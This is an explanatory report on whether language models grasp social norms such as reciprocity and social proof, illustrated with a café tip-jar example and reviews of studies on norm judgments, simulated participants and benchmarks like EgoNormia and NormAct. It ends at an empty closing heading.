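# Do language models understand social norms such as reciprocity and social proof, and can they stand in for people in experiments?

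## What social norms are, and how a language model stands in for a person

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as how to queue, what to wear to a funeral and whether to return a favour. People follow these rules partly because they see others following them, and partly because they expect approval if they comply and disapproval if they don't. Psychologists and economists have studied norms for decades, mostly by putting people in a situation, changing one feature of it and recording what they do.

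In the early 2020s, some researchers began to run experiments of this kind on language models instead of people. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. The researcher describes a person and a situation, and the model writes what that person does next, which costs far less than recruiting people. The output is a useful guide to real behaviour only if, among other things, models handle norms the way people do. Researchers disagree about whether they do, partly because "norm" and "understanding a norm" can each mean several things.

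A small example is enough to distinguish the meanings. A customer in a café has just paid for a coffee. The tip jar beside the till is either empty or full of coins and notes. Does the customer leave a tip, and does that depend on whether the jar is full?

### When a rule is a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given an influential account. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, defines a social norm by the preferences and expectations of the people who follow it, and not by their behaviour. Take the rule "leave a tip at the counter". It is a social norm among the café's customers if enough of them

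- know the rule and know that it applies at counters like this one, and
- prefer to follow it provided that they believe enough other customers tip (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough people think they ought to tip (a normative expectation).

Some customers also need to believe that others might punish them for walking off, if only with a look.

The words "provided that" matter most. A customer for whom tipping is a social norm would stop wanting to tip if she learned that nobody else did, or that nobody cared, so watching her tip is not enough to show that she follows a norm. A norm can also exist where nobody is seen to act on it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They knew that favours should be returned, and tried never to owe one. A customer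 who picks the till without a tip jar similarly avoids a situation where she would be expected to tip.

The same condition distinguishes social norms from habits and moral rules. Wearing a coat in a Pittsburgh winter is a habit, because people would keep doing it even if everyone else stopped. To separate moral rules from social norms, Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, looks at which excuses people accept. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but "all my fellow soldiers did it" does not excuse murdering prisoners. She grants that the line between moral and social norms is open to debate. Conventions, such as driving on the right, do depend on what others do, but hardly anyone is tempted to break them, whereas people are tempted not to tip because tipping costs money.

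The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard form of that conflict. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Someone who cares only about money will defect, because defecting earns 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Bicchieri's norm follower most prefers that both cooperate, then that both defect, then defecting alone, and finally cooperating alone. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the norm follower, and let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 4p + (1 − p) and defecting 2p + 3(1 − p), so the norm follower cooperates when p is above one half and defects when it is below, even though their preferences stay the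 same. In a test of a language model, then, a simulated customer who tips every time, whatever the jar looks like, may be generous, but gives no evidence of following a social norm in this sense.

It is also not enough to know what people personally think is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes personal normative beliefs ("people ought to tip") from normative expectations ("others think people ought to tip"), and reports that often only the expectations affect behaviour. The two can differ widely. In one set of interviews in the early 1970s, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

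### What others do and what others approve of

Psychologists usually work with a simpler division. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish the descriptive norm, what most people in a situation do, from the injunctive norm, what most people approve or disapprove of. A full tip jar is evidence of the descriptive norm, and the barista's raised eyebrow is evidence of the injunctive one. The two usually agree, so researchers have to contrive situations where they differ to see which one is influencing people.

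Cialdini and colleagues studied littering, which nearly everyone disapproves of. They left a handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car in a hospital car park and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. 41 per cent of drivers threw the handbill on the floor when the researchers had strewn it with rubbish, compared with 11 per cent when they had swept it clean. Drivers presumably disapproved of littering equally in both cases. The gap was larger when a stranger drew the driver's attention to the floor by dropping a handbill (54 against 6 per cent) than when the stranger just walked past (32 against 14 per cent).

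Oddly, seeing someone litter a clean floor in this experiment seemed to make people litter less (6 per cent against 14). That drop was not statistically significant on its own, and neither was a similar one in a follow-up at an amusement park, where 18 per cent of people littered a clean path and 10 per cent littered a path with a single handbill on it. A 2021 replication, summarised in FORRT's *Social Norms*, again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering, but observed that even one piece of litter could lead people to drop their own. It is therefore doubtful that a single piece of litter reduces littering, though the main effect of the surroundings looks solid.

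Attention poses a problem for simulations. A real customer may never notice the jar, but a simulated customer is given a short paragraph in which the jar is one of perhaps four facts, so the researcher has already drawn attention to it.

### Two reasons to follow the crowd

If the full jar does lead more customers to tip, one explanation is social proof, the tendency to take other people's choices as a reason to choose the same. Cialdini and colleagues put the reasoning as "If everyone is doing it, it must be a sensible thing to do." This shortcut often works, and it saves people the trouble of finding out for themselves. Its effect also depends on who the other people are. The W. P. Carey School of Business (2007), in an article on Cialdini's work, describes a 1960s study in which New Yorkers were very likely to return a lost wallet after hearing that another New Yorker had tried to return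 it. Hearing that a foreigner had tried had no influence on them.

The other explanation is that the customer doesn't want to look mean. Deutsch and Gerard gave these two forces their standard names in 1955, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. An influence is informational when a person accepts what others say or do as evidence about reality, and normative when the person conforms to meet others' expectations. Deutsch and Gerard thought the two usually occur together, and tried to vary one while holding the other steady.

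Their 101 subjects, students at New York University, had to say which of three lines matched a given line, an easy task devised by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In each of two series of 18 rounds, the other participants appeared to agree on a wrong answer 12 times. Students who sat face to face with three confederates went along with the error 7.1 times on average across both series. Students behind partitions, who saw the others' supposed answers only as lights on a panel, did so 5.9 times. When the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average more than doubled, to 12.5. The lights carried the same information and the prize rewarded accuracy, so the increase is hard to explain except by a sense of obligation to the group. Seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned such a feeling unprompted. The 5.9 errors behind the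 partitions do not measure informational influence alone, though, because many students had not realised that nobody could identify them.

Two customers in a café can leave the same tip for different reasons. A tourist who doesn't know whether people tip in this country looks at the jar and copies what she sees. A regular who knows the custom tips only when the barista is looking. An experimenter can tell them apart by having the barista turn away, since only the regular should then stop tipping.

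The pull on the regular is also called social pressure, which is the pull to conform that comes from expecting approval or disapproval. This term is less ambiguous than "normative influence", because "normative" also commonly means "about how one should act". "Customers ought to tip" is a normative statement in that sense, and someone can sincerely say it without feeling any pressure to tip. A model's good score on normative questions is therefore no evidence that anything like normative influence shapes its choices.

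### Returning good for good

If the barista has been kind to the customer, the norm of reciprocity also applies. The sociologist Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish version of his essay, suggests that this norm is universal and has two minimal requirements: people should help those who have helped them, and should not injure them. A duty of reciprocity comes from what the other person has already done, rather than from a position such as husband or civil servant. How much a person owes depends on how badly he needed the help, what the giver gave up to provide it, and whether the giver acted freely and without thought of gain.

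Gouldner also describes a negative norm of reciprocity, under which people return injuries. Its clearest case is "an eye for an eye". Lodewijkx, in the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*, adds that people may legitimately penalise those who fail to reciprocate. This report therefore uses "reciprocity" to mean returning good for good and harm for harm.

Reciprocity is usually divided into direct and indirect kinds, a distinction Leng and Yuan (2023) use in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, which tests several language models on economic games. Direct reciprocity is an exchange between two parties. Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. For example, a customer might tip a barista more after hearing that the barista once ran down the street to return a stranger's umbrella. The customer is rewarding a kindness that somebody else received. Economists often measure direct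 reciprocity with the trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to send back.

An experiment can vary the barista's kindness and how full the tip jar is separately. Extra care over the coffee gives the customer something to repay even if the jar is empty, and a full jar is evidence that other customers tipped even if the service was poor. If an experiment changes both at once, we can't tell which norm the customer was following.

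### How a language model plays the customer

A simulated participant is a language model that a researcher prompts to make choices as a person in an experiment would. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) describe an early and unusually explicit method in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They write a program that combines a persona, a situation and an unfinished sentence into a short text, which the model completes by making a choice. In one of their experiments, a Ms. Olson is asked whether a sentence is grammatical. The text stops just before her answer, and the model supplies it. The program then runs the text again with a different title and surname. Their personas consisted only of a title and surname, though they note that one could add age or occupation.

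In the café example, the text might say that Mr. Garcia has paid for his coffee and that the tip jar on the counter is full, then end with "Mr. Garcia decided to". A model of this kind assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so the researcher can read off the result without running the text a thousand times. Suppose "leave a tip" gets 0.54 and "leave nothing" gets 0.36. Aher and colleagues call their sum, 0.90, the validity rate. The other 0.10 goes to continuations that don't answer the question. Dividing 0.54 by 0.90 gives a tipping rate of 60 per cent. Aher and colleagues advise rewording the prompt until the validity rate is close to 1 before looking at the outcome, so that nobody tunes the wording towards the result they hope for.

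The researcher then empties the jar, changes nothing else, and repeats the procedure. If 45 per cent now tip, the treatment effect (the difference that one changed condition makes to the outcome) is 15 percentage points, which is the number to compare with the effect in people. These percentages are less like survey results than they look, because all the Garcias and Olsons come from the same model and differ only by name and by chance.

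Aher and colleagues tried the method on four well-known studies. In three, the largest model reproduced the human findings on how people respond to unfair offers of money, how they misread certain tricky sentences, and how far they obey an order to give electric shocks. Because the model's training text may have included descriptions of famous experiments, the researchers also wrote new versions of several tasks, including a new obedience scenario. The fourth study asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. People's estimates vary widely around the true value, but with the newer models, most simulated participants gave exactly correct answers.

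The suspected cause is the training that turns a base model into an aligned model. Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. They then usually train it further to give responses that people approve of, such as truthful and helpful ones, which makes it an aligned model. Aher and colleagues did not find the excess accuracy in the earlier models they tested, and they suggest that alignment may have produced it, though they did not test this directly. Alignment might affect manners in the same way, making every simulated customer tip because a well-behaved assistant would, but this is an untested guess.

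Saying that a model "chooses" or "reciprocates" is also only a manner of speaking. Leng and Yuan use such terms as labels for statistical regularities that models learn in training, and don't attribute intentions to the models. A researcher who wants to forecast what people do may need only these regularities.

### Four things "understanding a norm" can mean

A model might do well on one of the following questions and badly on the next.

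| What the model does | Question about the tip jar | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Judges what is appropriate | Is it rude to leave nothing when the jar is full? | People's ratings of the same act |
| Predicts what people do | Of 100 customers who see a full jar, how many tip? | The share who really tip |
| Chooses as people choose | Mr. Garcia sees a full jar. Does he tip? (Many runs, then again with an empty jar) | The share who tip, and how far it shifts with the jar |
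| Produces the same group outcome | Fifty customers come in one after another, each seeing what the others left. How full is the jar by evening? | Real jars, including how much they vary from day to day |

Judgments and predictions are both statements, which makes them easy to collect, and together they are called norm judgments. They need not match each other, as the landlord example showed, and neither has to match a choice. A model could predict that 60 customers in 100 will tip and then, playing the customer 100 times, tip every time. Each tip would look natural, but the sample would still be wrong. Aher and colleagues point out that people's actions also sometimes contradict their answers to questions. To tell whether a gap between a model's statements and its choices departs from human behaviour, we therefore have to compare it with the same gap in people.

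Group outcomes are even harder to reproduce, because each choice changes what the next person sees. The best-known human study of this is the Music Lab experiment, in which listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song. Suppose that 6 in 10 real customers tip when there is money in the jar and 3 in 10 when it is empty, while for simulated customers the figures are 9 in 10 and 6 in 10. The treatment effect is 30 percentage points in both cases, so the model would pass a test of individual choices that measured only this effect. But if the jar starts each morning empty, the first three real customers will all leave without tipping on about one morning in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), compared with about one in sixteen for simulated customers (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.06).

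## The view that models already know social norms as well as people do

The case that language models already know social norms rests mainly on norm judgments, meaning models' statements of what is appropriate. In May 2025, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, to estimate how appropriate Americans find 555 everyday acts. They report in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) that its estimates came closer to the American average than the ratings of any of the 555 Americans in their sample.

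### What Americans find appropriate

The researchers created their 555 scenarios by pairing each of 37 behaviours, such as belching, reading and taking a selfie, with each of 15 situations, such as on a bus, in church and at a job interview. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers instead prompted the model to imagine people from the United States rating each scenario and to estimate their average rating to two decimals. They asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

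Earlier tests, such as NormBank and EgoNormia, mostly scored models against an answer key. Strimling and colleagues treated the model as one more participant. They measured how far each person's ratings were, on average, from the average rating for each scenario, and did the same for the model. GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average. Since people could only give whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and these were still closer to the average than the ratings of 553 of the 555 participants. In August 2025 they repeated the test with three newer models. With rounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 per cent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 96 per cent. All three did slightly better without rounding.

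The design extends a 1974 study, which the models may have been trained on. But that study can't have covered selfies or laptops, so training on it could explain at most part of the result.

Models also seem to apply the basic rule of indirect reciprocity. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* describes a test of 21 models with 43,200 prompts. In each prompt, one person either helped or refused to help another, and the model had to rate the first person's reputation as good or bad, given its earlier rating of the second. All the models except Llama 2 7B generally rated people good for helping someone good and bad for refusing to help someone good. Theorists have found that norms with these two features sustain cooperation best. The models' ratings agree with a theory, but we would still need to know how people judge the same cases.

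GPT-4.5's average error was 0.68, but some of its errors were much larger. It rated reading in church at 2.73, whereas people's average rating was 6.43. The table gives the errors of all four models on six of the ten scenarios where GPT-4.5 did worst. A plus sign means the model rated the act as more appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
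|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |

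Strimling and colleagues suspect that people took "reading in church" to mean hymns and scripture, while the models treated it as a private and possibly disruptive activity. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess. Some errors were specific to one model. GPT-4.5 did worst on waving to a friend in one's own room, but the newer models made only small errors on that scenario. Other errors were shared. All four models judged mumbling at the movies too harshly and kissing there too leniently. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of every pair of models were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.60, so a second model is an unreliable check on the first.

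### One average against many personal ratings

The models scored better than people in these results, but the two were doing different tasks. The model predicted the average rating, while each person gave her own. As Häggström (2025) notes in the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms*, good performance here means deviating as little as possible from the average human judgement. Someone who disagrees with the majority therefore scores badly even if she knows exactly what the majority thinks.

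We can estimate how much this helps the model. Suppose that people's ratings of each scenario follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. This figure is assumed, but it is realistic, because Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario and a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 (0.32 × √40). On a bell curve, the average distance from the centre is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average.

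On any single scenario, about 35 per cent of people would come closer to the average rating than a predictor that is always off by 0.9. But each participant's score is an average over 50 scenarios, so lucky and unlucky ratings largely cancel out. If people differed only by chance, nearly all their scores would fall between 1.1 and 2.1, and practically nobody would score below 0.9.

A predictor with an average error of 0.9 can also misjudge some norms badly. If it is off by 0.6 points on 500 scenarios and by 3.6 on the other 55, its average error is still about 0.9. That is lower than nearly everyone's, even though the predictor badly misjudges about one norm in ten.

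Strimling and colleagues anticipated the objection. In their view, a person who rates how appropriate something is reports what she takes the shared standard to be more than her own preference. Her rating is then an estimate of the same thing that the model estimates, and its distance from the average is an error. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what others think, as evidence that people do try to infer others' attitudes. That research seems to support the objection too, because in pluralistic ignorance people's private views differ from their estimates of other people's views, as they did among the landlords of the 1970s. Someone asked how appropriate something is could answer with either one.

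A better reply is to give people the model's task, which the same team later did. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) compared six models with 320 people who also had to estimate the average ratings. The models clearly outperformed the average person, so the mismatch between the tasks can't be the whole explanation, although this is a weaker claim than outperforming nearly everyone.

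People often erred by giving extreme answers, as if an act were simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average. Someone who answers 0 for an act with an average of 2 is off by two points but may still know not to do it. So part of the models' advantage may come from estimating averages better rather than knowing the norms better.

The follow-up also found that people make different errors, so averaging their estimates cancels much of the error. Averaging models' estimates helped little, because their errors were similar across runs and even across models. The best estimates came from combining people with models. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) treat a model as an aggregator of human opinion in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, which may explain these results. They assume that the more often people endorse a statement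 in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. A single answer from a model would then already resemble the combined judgment of many people, and asking again would add little. This would help researchers estimate the average judgment, but it would make models less useful for simulating a thousand participants, who might all give the same answer about whether it is rude to read in church.

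### Forecasting experiments

Simulated participants also have to react to a change in the situation as people do, which ratings of fixed scenarios don't test. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested this more directly in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Nature, 2026). They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans in advance.

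GPT-4 received a description of a hypothetical American, the material that participants in one condition had seen, and the survey question, and estimated the person's answer. The researchers calculated a simulated treatment effect from the difference in answers between conditions and compared it with the real one. The simulated and real effects correlated strongly, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled predictions of human forecasters. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the archive with 476 effects.

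GPT-4 might have memorised the results, so the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the time its training data ended. The correlation remained high for these studies, and in the working paper it was even slightly higher, at 0.90. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the result. GPT-4's training data may well have included similar experiments, but human experts have also read about such experiments.

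An earlier, much smaller test had a similar result. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

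A model's predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the QUT School of Economics and Finance. In a second archive of 15 megastudies (large experiments that each test many interventions), the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled experts.

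A researcher who wants to know which of five messages is likely to work best could reasonably consult GPT-4. Using the predicted effect to decide how many people to recruit would be a mistake, because if the real effect is half the predicted size, detecting it takes about four times as many participants. The main archive consists of survey experiments, so it is better evidence of what people say after reading something than of whether they tip.

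### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Ashokkumar and colleagues could check the simulated effects because they had the real ones. Researchers often want simulations where no experiment exists, so they check instead whether the simulated answers look like real people's answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, argue that this is a poor substitute. If 52 per cent of real customers tip when the jar is full and 48 per cent when it is empty, a model that predicts 50 per cent in both cases is off by only two points each time but misses the effect of the jar entirely.

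Li and Ji tested the argument on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 interventions about climate change, or none. Some interventions appealed to group norms, while others had people do things like write a letter to future generations. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, using a task that let participants get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji gave three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) each participant's profile and the text of any intervention that participant received. They compared the models' results with those of two standard regression methods, which learn from real answers.

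On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average, only slightly more than the regressions' 23.0 and 23.7. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' 4.3 to 4.4. The correlation between the two kinds of error across countries was only 0.10, so the models didn't reliably estimate effects more accurately where their simulated answers were more realistic.

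Li and Ji also chose prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. A prompt that included the real answers of six similar people produced the most realistic answers from all three models, but it made the treatment effects less accurate in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. With Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another prompt, which had the models reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour, reduced the overall effect error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, but a researcher selecting for realism would not consistently have picked it.

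Part of the problem seems to be that the models link people's actions too closely to their beliefs. Among real participants, belief in climate change was barely related to action, with a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulated data the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned from values to behaviour. When Li and Ji weakened or reversed the persuasive content of an intervention, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those on action followed no consistent pattern. In the models' favour, their estimates were more accurate for interventions that used group norms than for those that asked people to imagine themselves in a situation.

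None of this contradicts Ashokkumar and colleagues, who compared the effects in simulated responses with the effects in people and didn't rely on the answers being realistic. A model that doubles every effect can have a high correlation and a large absolute error. Li and Ji's argument is a stronger objection to using Strimling and colleagues' result to justify simulated participants, because a model can match the average rating of an act and still be wrong about how people's behaviour changes as the jar fills up.

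The size of the gap with better models is much less clear. Li and Ji used lightweight models, and regressions that learn from real answers are a demanding standard of comparison. Li and Ji found the same weak link between realism and accurate effects in two further experiments with 20,785 people, but those were also about climate change.

### Norms outside the United States

Strimling and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for other cultures, and three of them have since tested this. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

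Within a society, the models were off by an average of 0.68 to 0.93 points on a scale five points wide. That is 14 to 19 per cent of the scale, compared with 8 to 10 per cent for the unrounded estimates in the American study, though the scenarios and samples differ. The models had more trouble with differences between societies. Their estimates varied less than half as much from one society to another as the survey averages did, and they predicted only weakly which societies were stricter about a given act, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Many norms are widely shared, such as that laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral, so a model can do passably within each society and still miss how societies differ.

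Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences when vulgarity is involved. Prompts in local languages improved accuracy modestly. None of the four models reproduced the difference the survey found between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or Arabic.

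The human samples were unrepresentative, since on average 70 per cent of the participants in a society were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30, so the makeup of the samples is probably not the main reason the correlation is low.

Smith (2026), in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Researchers therefore can't correct simulated results by doubling every group difference, as they could if models shrank them all by about half.

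Eriksson and colleagues also tried leaving the society out of the prompt. Three of the four models then gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. But these estimates were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers. When the 90 societies were ranked by how closely their survey ratings matched the estimates, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A researcher who forgets to name a country is therefore likely to get the model's estimate of American norms, which may differ from what Americans report.

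## The view that models still fall short of people on norms

When we ask a model how appropriate it is to read in church, we tell it that a norm is at stake and which act the norm covers. In ordinary life, people have to work this out themselves. A customer has to notice the tip jar, realise that it calls for something, and weigh that against the impatient queue behind her. Some researchers hold that this ability is a large part of understanding norms, and that models are bad at it.

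Older tests can't settle whether models still fall short of people on norms, because models soon did well on them. *Measuring Social Norms of Large Language Models* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) used 12,383 multiple-choice questions from IXL, a learning website that follows the US school curriculum. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 89.4 per cent correctly, and 91.0 per cent with web search, a calculator and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers put the human level at 90, the score IXL treats as mastery of a skill, though that score is not a simple percentage of correct answers. They also used "social norm" very broadly. One question asks which of four sentences is an example of a law, and another asks which states a fact. Since then, researchers have built tests in which models must watch a situation, act in it, or work out its rules.

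### Choosing what to do in a video

The best-known of these tests is EgoNormia. Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *EGONORMIA*, wrote 1,853 questions about videos that people had filmed with cameras they were wearing. The model sees one frame per second, up to the moment when the wearer has to do something. It then picks the most appropriate of five next actions and the best of five justifications. (A third task, marking every sensible action, has a separate score.)

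In one video, somebody ahead has a boot stuck in the mud. The options are to

- step into the mud and help to free the boot,
- keep a distance and offer encouragement,
- go to the dry ground and let the person use you as an anchor,
- step back and take another route, or
- do none of these.

The correct answer is to go to the dry ground, and the matching justification is that stable support helps the other person without the risk of getting stuck too. Each of the other three actions is also supported by a norm, such as helping, respecting personal space or staying safe, so knowing these norms separately isn't enough to choose correctly.

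To produce the wrong options, the researchers had a model describe the scene, generate three altered versions of it, and write an action that would suit each one. In their example, someone walking a dog beside a road should keep it on a lead. One wrong answer is to let the dog guide you by its harness, which would be right for a blind person with a guide dog. The researchers then dropped questions that a model could answer without the video, and had two American annotators check every answer.

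Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, getting both the action and the justification right on 53.9 per cent of questions. People scored 92.4 per cent, and always choosing the same option would score at most 25.3 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Rezaei and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, with 53.7 per cent.

To find out why models failed, the researchers read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25 per cent to perception. Most often, the model chose an action that didn't suit the situation. Less often, it chose a sensible action when another norm mattered more. Taking this breakdown at face value, removing a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors to account for perception would raise its score only to about 65 per cent, still far below people.

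Nobody appears to have published full EgoNormia scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest available result is a small pilot in *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 543 EgoNormia questions where someone besides the camera wearer is present. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right action 66.9 per cent of the time, and the much older GPT-4o 56.7 per cent. GPT-4o scored only 45.1 per cent for actions on the full set, so the pilot's questions were probably easier, and Gemini 3 Flash's score suggests modest progress at most.

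### Which mug?

The sceptics draw different evidence from a text-only test. Suppose someone in a shared kitchen says "pass me a mug", and there is one clean mug and two with old coffee in them. If she is about to have a drink, she means the clean one, but if she is washing up, she probably means a dirty one. Her words don't specify which, so the listener has to rely on a norm about clean and dirty dishes.

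*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 9,000 generated scenes of this kind. Each scene describes a place, a task and five to eight objects, and ends in an ambiguous request. Seven kinds of scene involve a single norm, such as not clearing away things that somebody is still using. In the other two, norms conflict, for example when there is both a hazard and a dirty dish to deal with.

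Given only the description, the models picked the expected object about 44 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them, GPT-4.1, did so 57 per cent of the time. Adding a precise version in logical notation made little difference overall. But when the researchers also listed the norms in the prompt, the average rose to about 71 per cent, and GPT-4.1 got 99.6 per cent right. GPT-4.1's improvement is more informative than the averages, which probably understate what leading models could do because most of the models tested were small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

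It shows that applying a stated norm is different from using one unprompted. GPT-4.1 could reason from "serve with clean dishes" to the clean mug, but without the list it often didn't choose that mug. This matters for simulated participants. If a researcher adds "customers ought to tip" to the prompt and Mr. Garcia tips, his tip is not evidence that the model would have recognised the norm by itself.

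A less damaging explanation is that the list also showed the models which norms the researchers had in mind, and so how they would mark the answers. A model that had read an ambiguous request in another reasonable way would also do better with the list.

### Following a rule that nobody has mentioned

A newer experiment, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026), makes it easier to choose between these explanations because it varies how much the model is told. The experiment gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 550 everyday tasks in a simulated world. The model sees an image of the scene, receives a goal such as reaching a place across the road, and writes a sequence of actions. It can always reach the goal properly, for example by using the crosswalk, or improperly.

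When given only a goal, the models reached it in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the relevant norm in 24.7 per cent. Naming a broad category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and stating the rule itself raised it to 63.8 per cent. The models stayed out of private rooms 0.7 per cent of the time when given only the goal, and 71.3 per cent of the time when also given the rule. Naming a category doesn't give the answer away as a full list of norms might, so the improvement from doing so suggests that models know some norms they don't apply unprompted.

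Zhao and colleagues also tried other kinds of help with Gemini 3 Pro.

| What the prompt added to the goal and image | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6 | 21.6 |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6 | 24.5 |
| The broad category of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 |
| A description of the relevant facts, with no norm | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| The rule itself | 74.9 | 70.4 |

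Describing the relevant facts worked nearly as well as stating the rule, so Gemini 3 Pro must already have learned most of these norms. It mainly failed to identify which things in the image mattered. The general norms retrieved from the database hardly helped, though nobody checked whether they were relevant.

Zhao and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. Compliance was zero for washing used dishes when the prompt didn't mention it, but a volunteer with the same instructions might not bother to wash simulated dishes either. The experiment is good evidence that models' compliance depends on prompting, but much weaker evidence that people would do better.

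### Learning an unfamiliar norm

A model could have read about all the norms discussed so far. People also pick up customs that nobody explains to them when they move to new places. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this by placing a model in a small grid world, such as a café or a clothes shop. Each world has a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, like queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. The other characters go about their own errands, and a red cross marks anyone who breaks the rule.

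The model has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then has to complete new errands without ever breaking it, both in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. The best model succeeded in 55.3 per cent of these trials. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failures can't be explained by the use of old or small models.

The models sometimes changed course after receiving a red cross themselves, but made poor use of what happened to others. People ordinarily learn norms from others' experience too, as when a newcomer to a café learns about tipping by watching the customers ahead of her. However, grid worlds are an unusual setting for learning social norms, and some of the failures may come from trouble with positions and timing.

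### What else the tests measure

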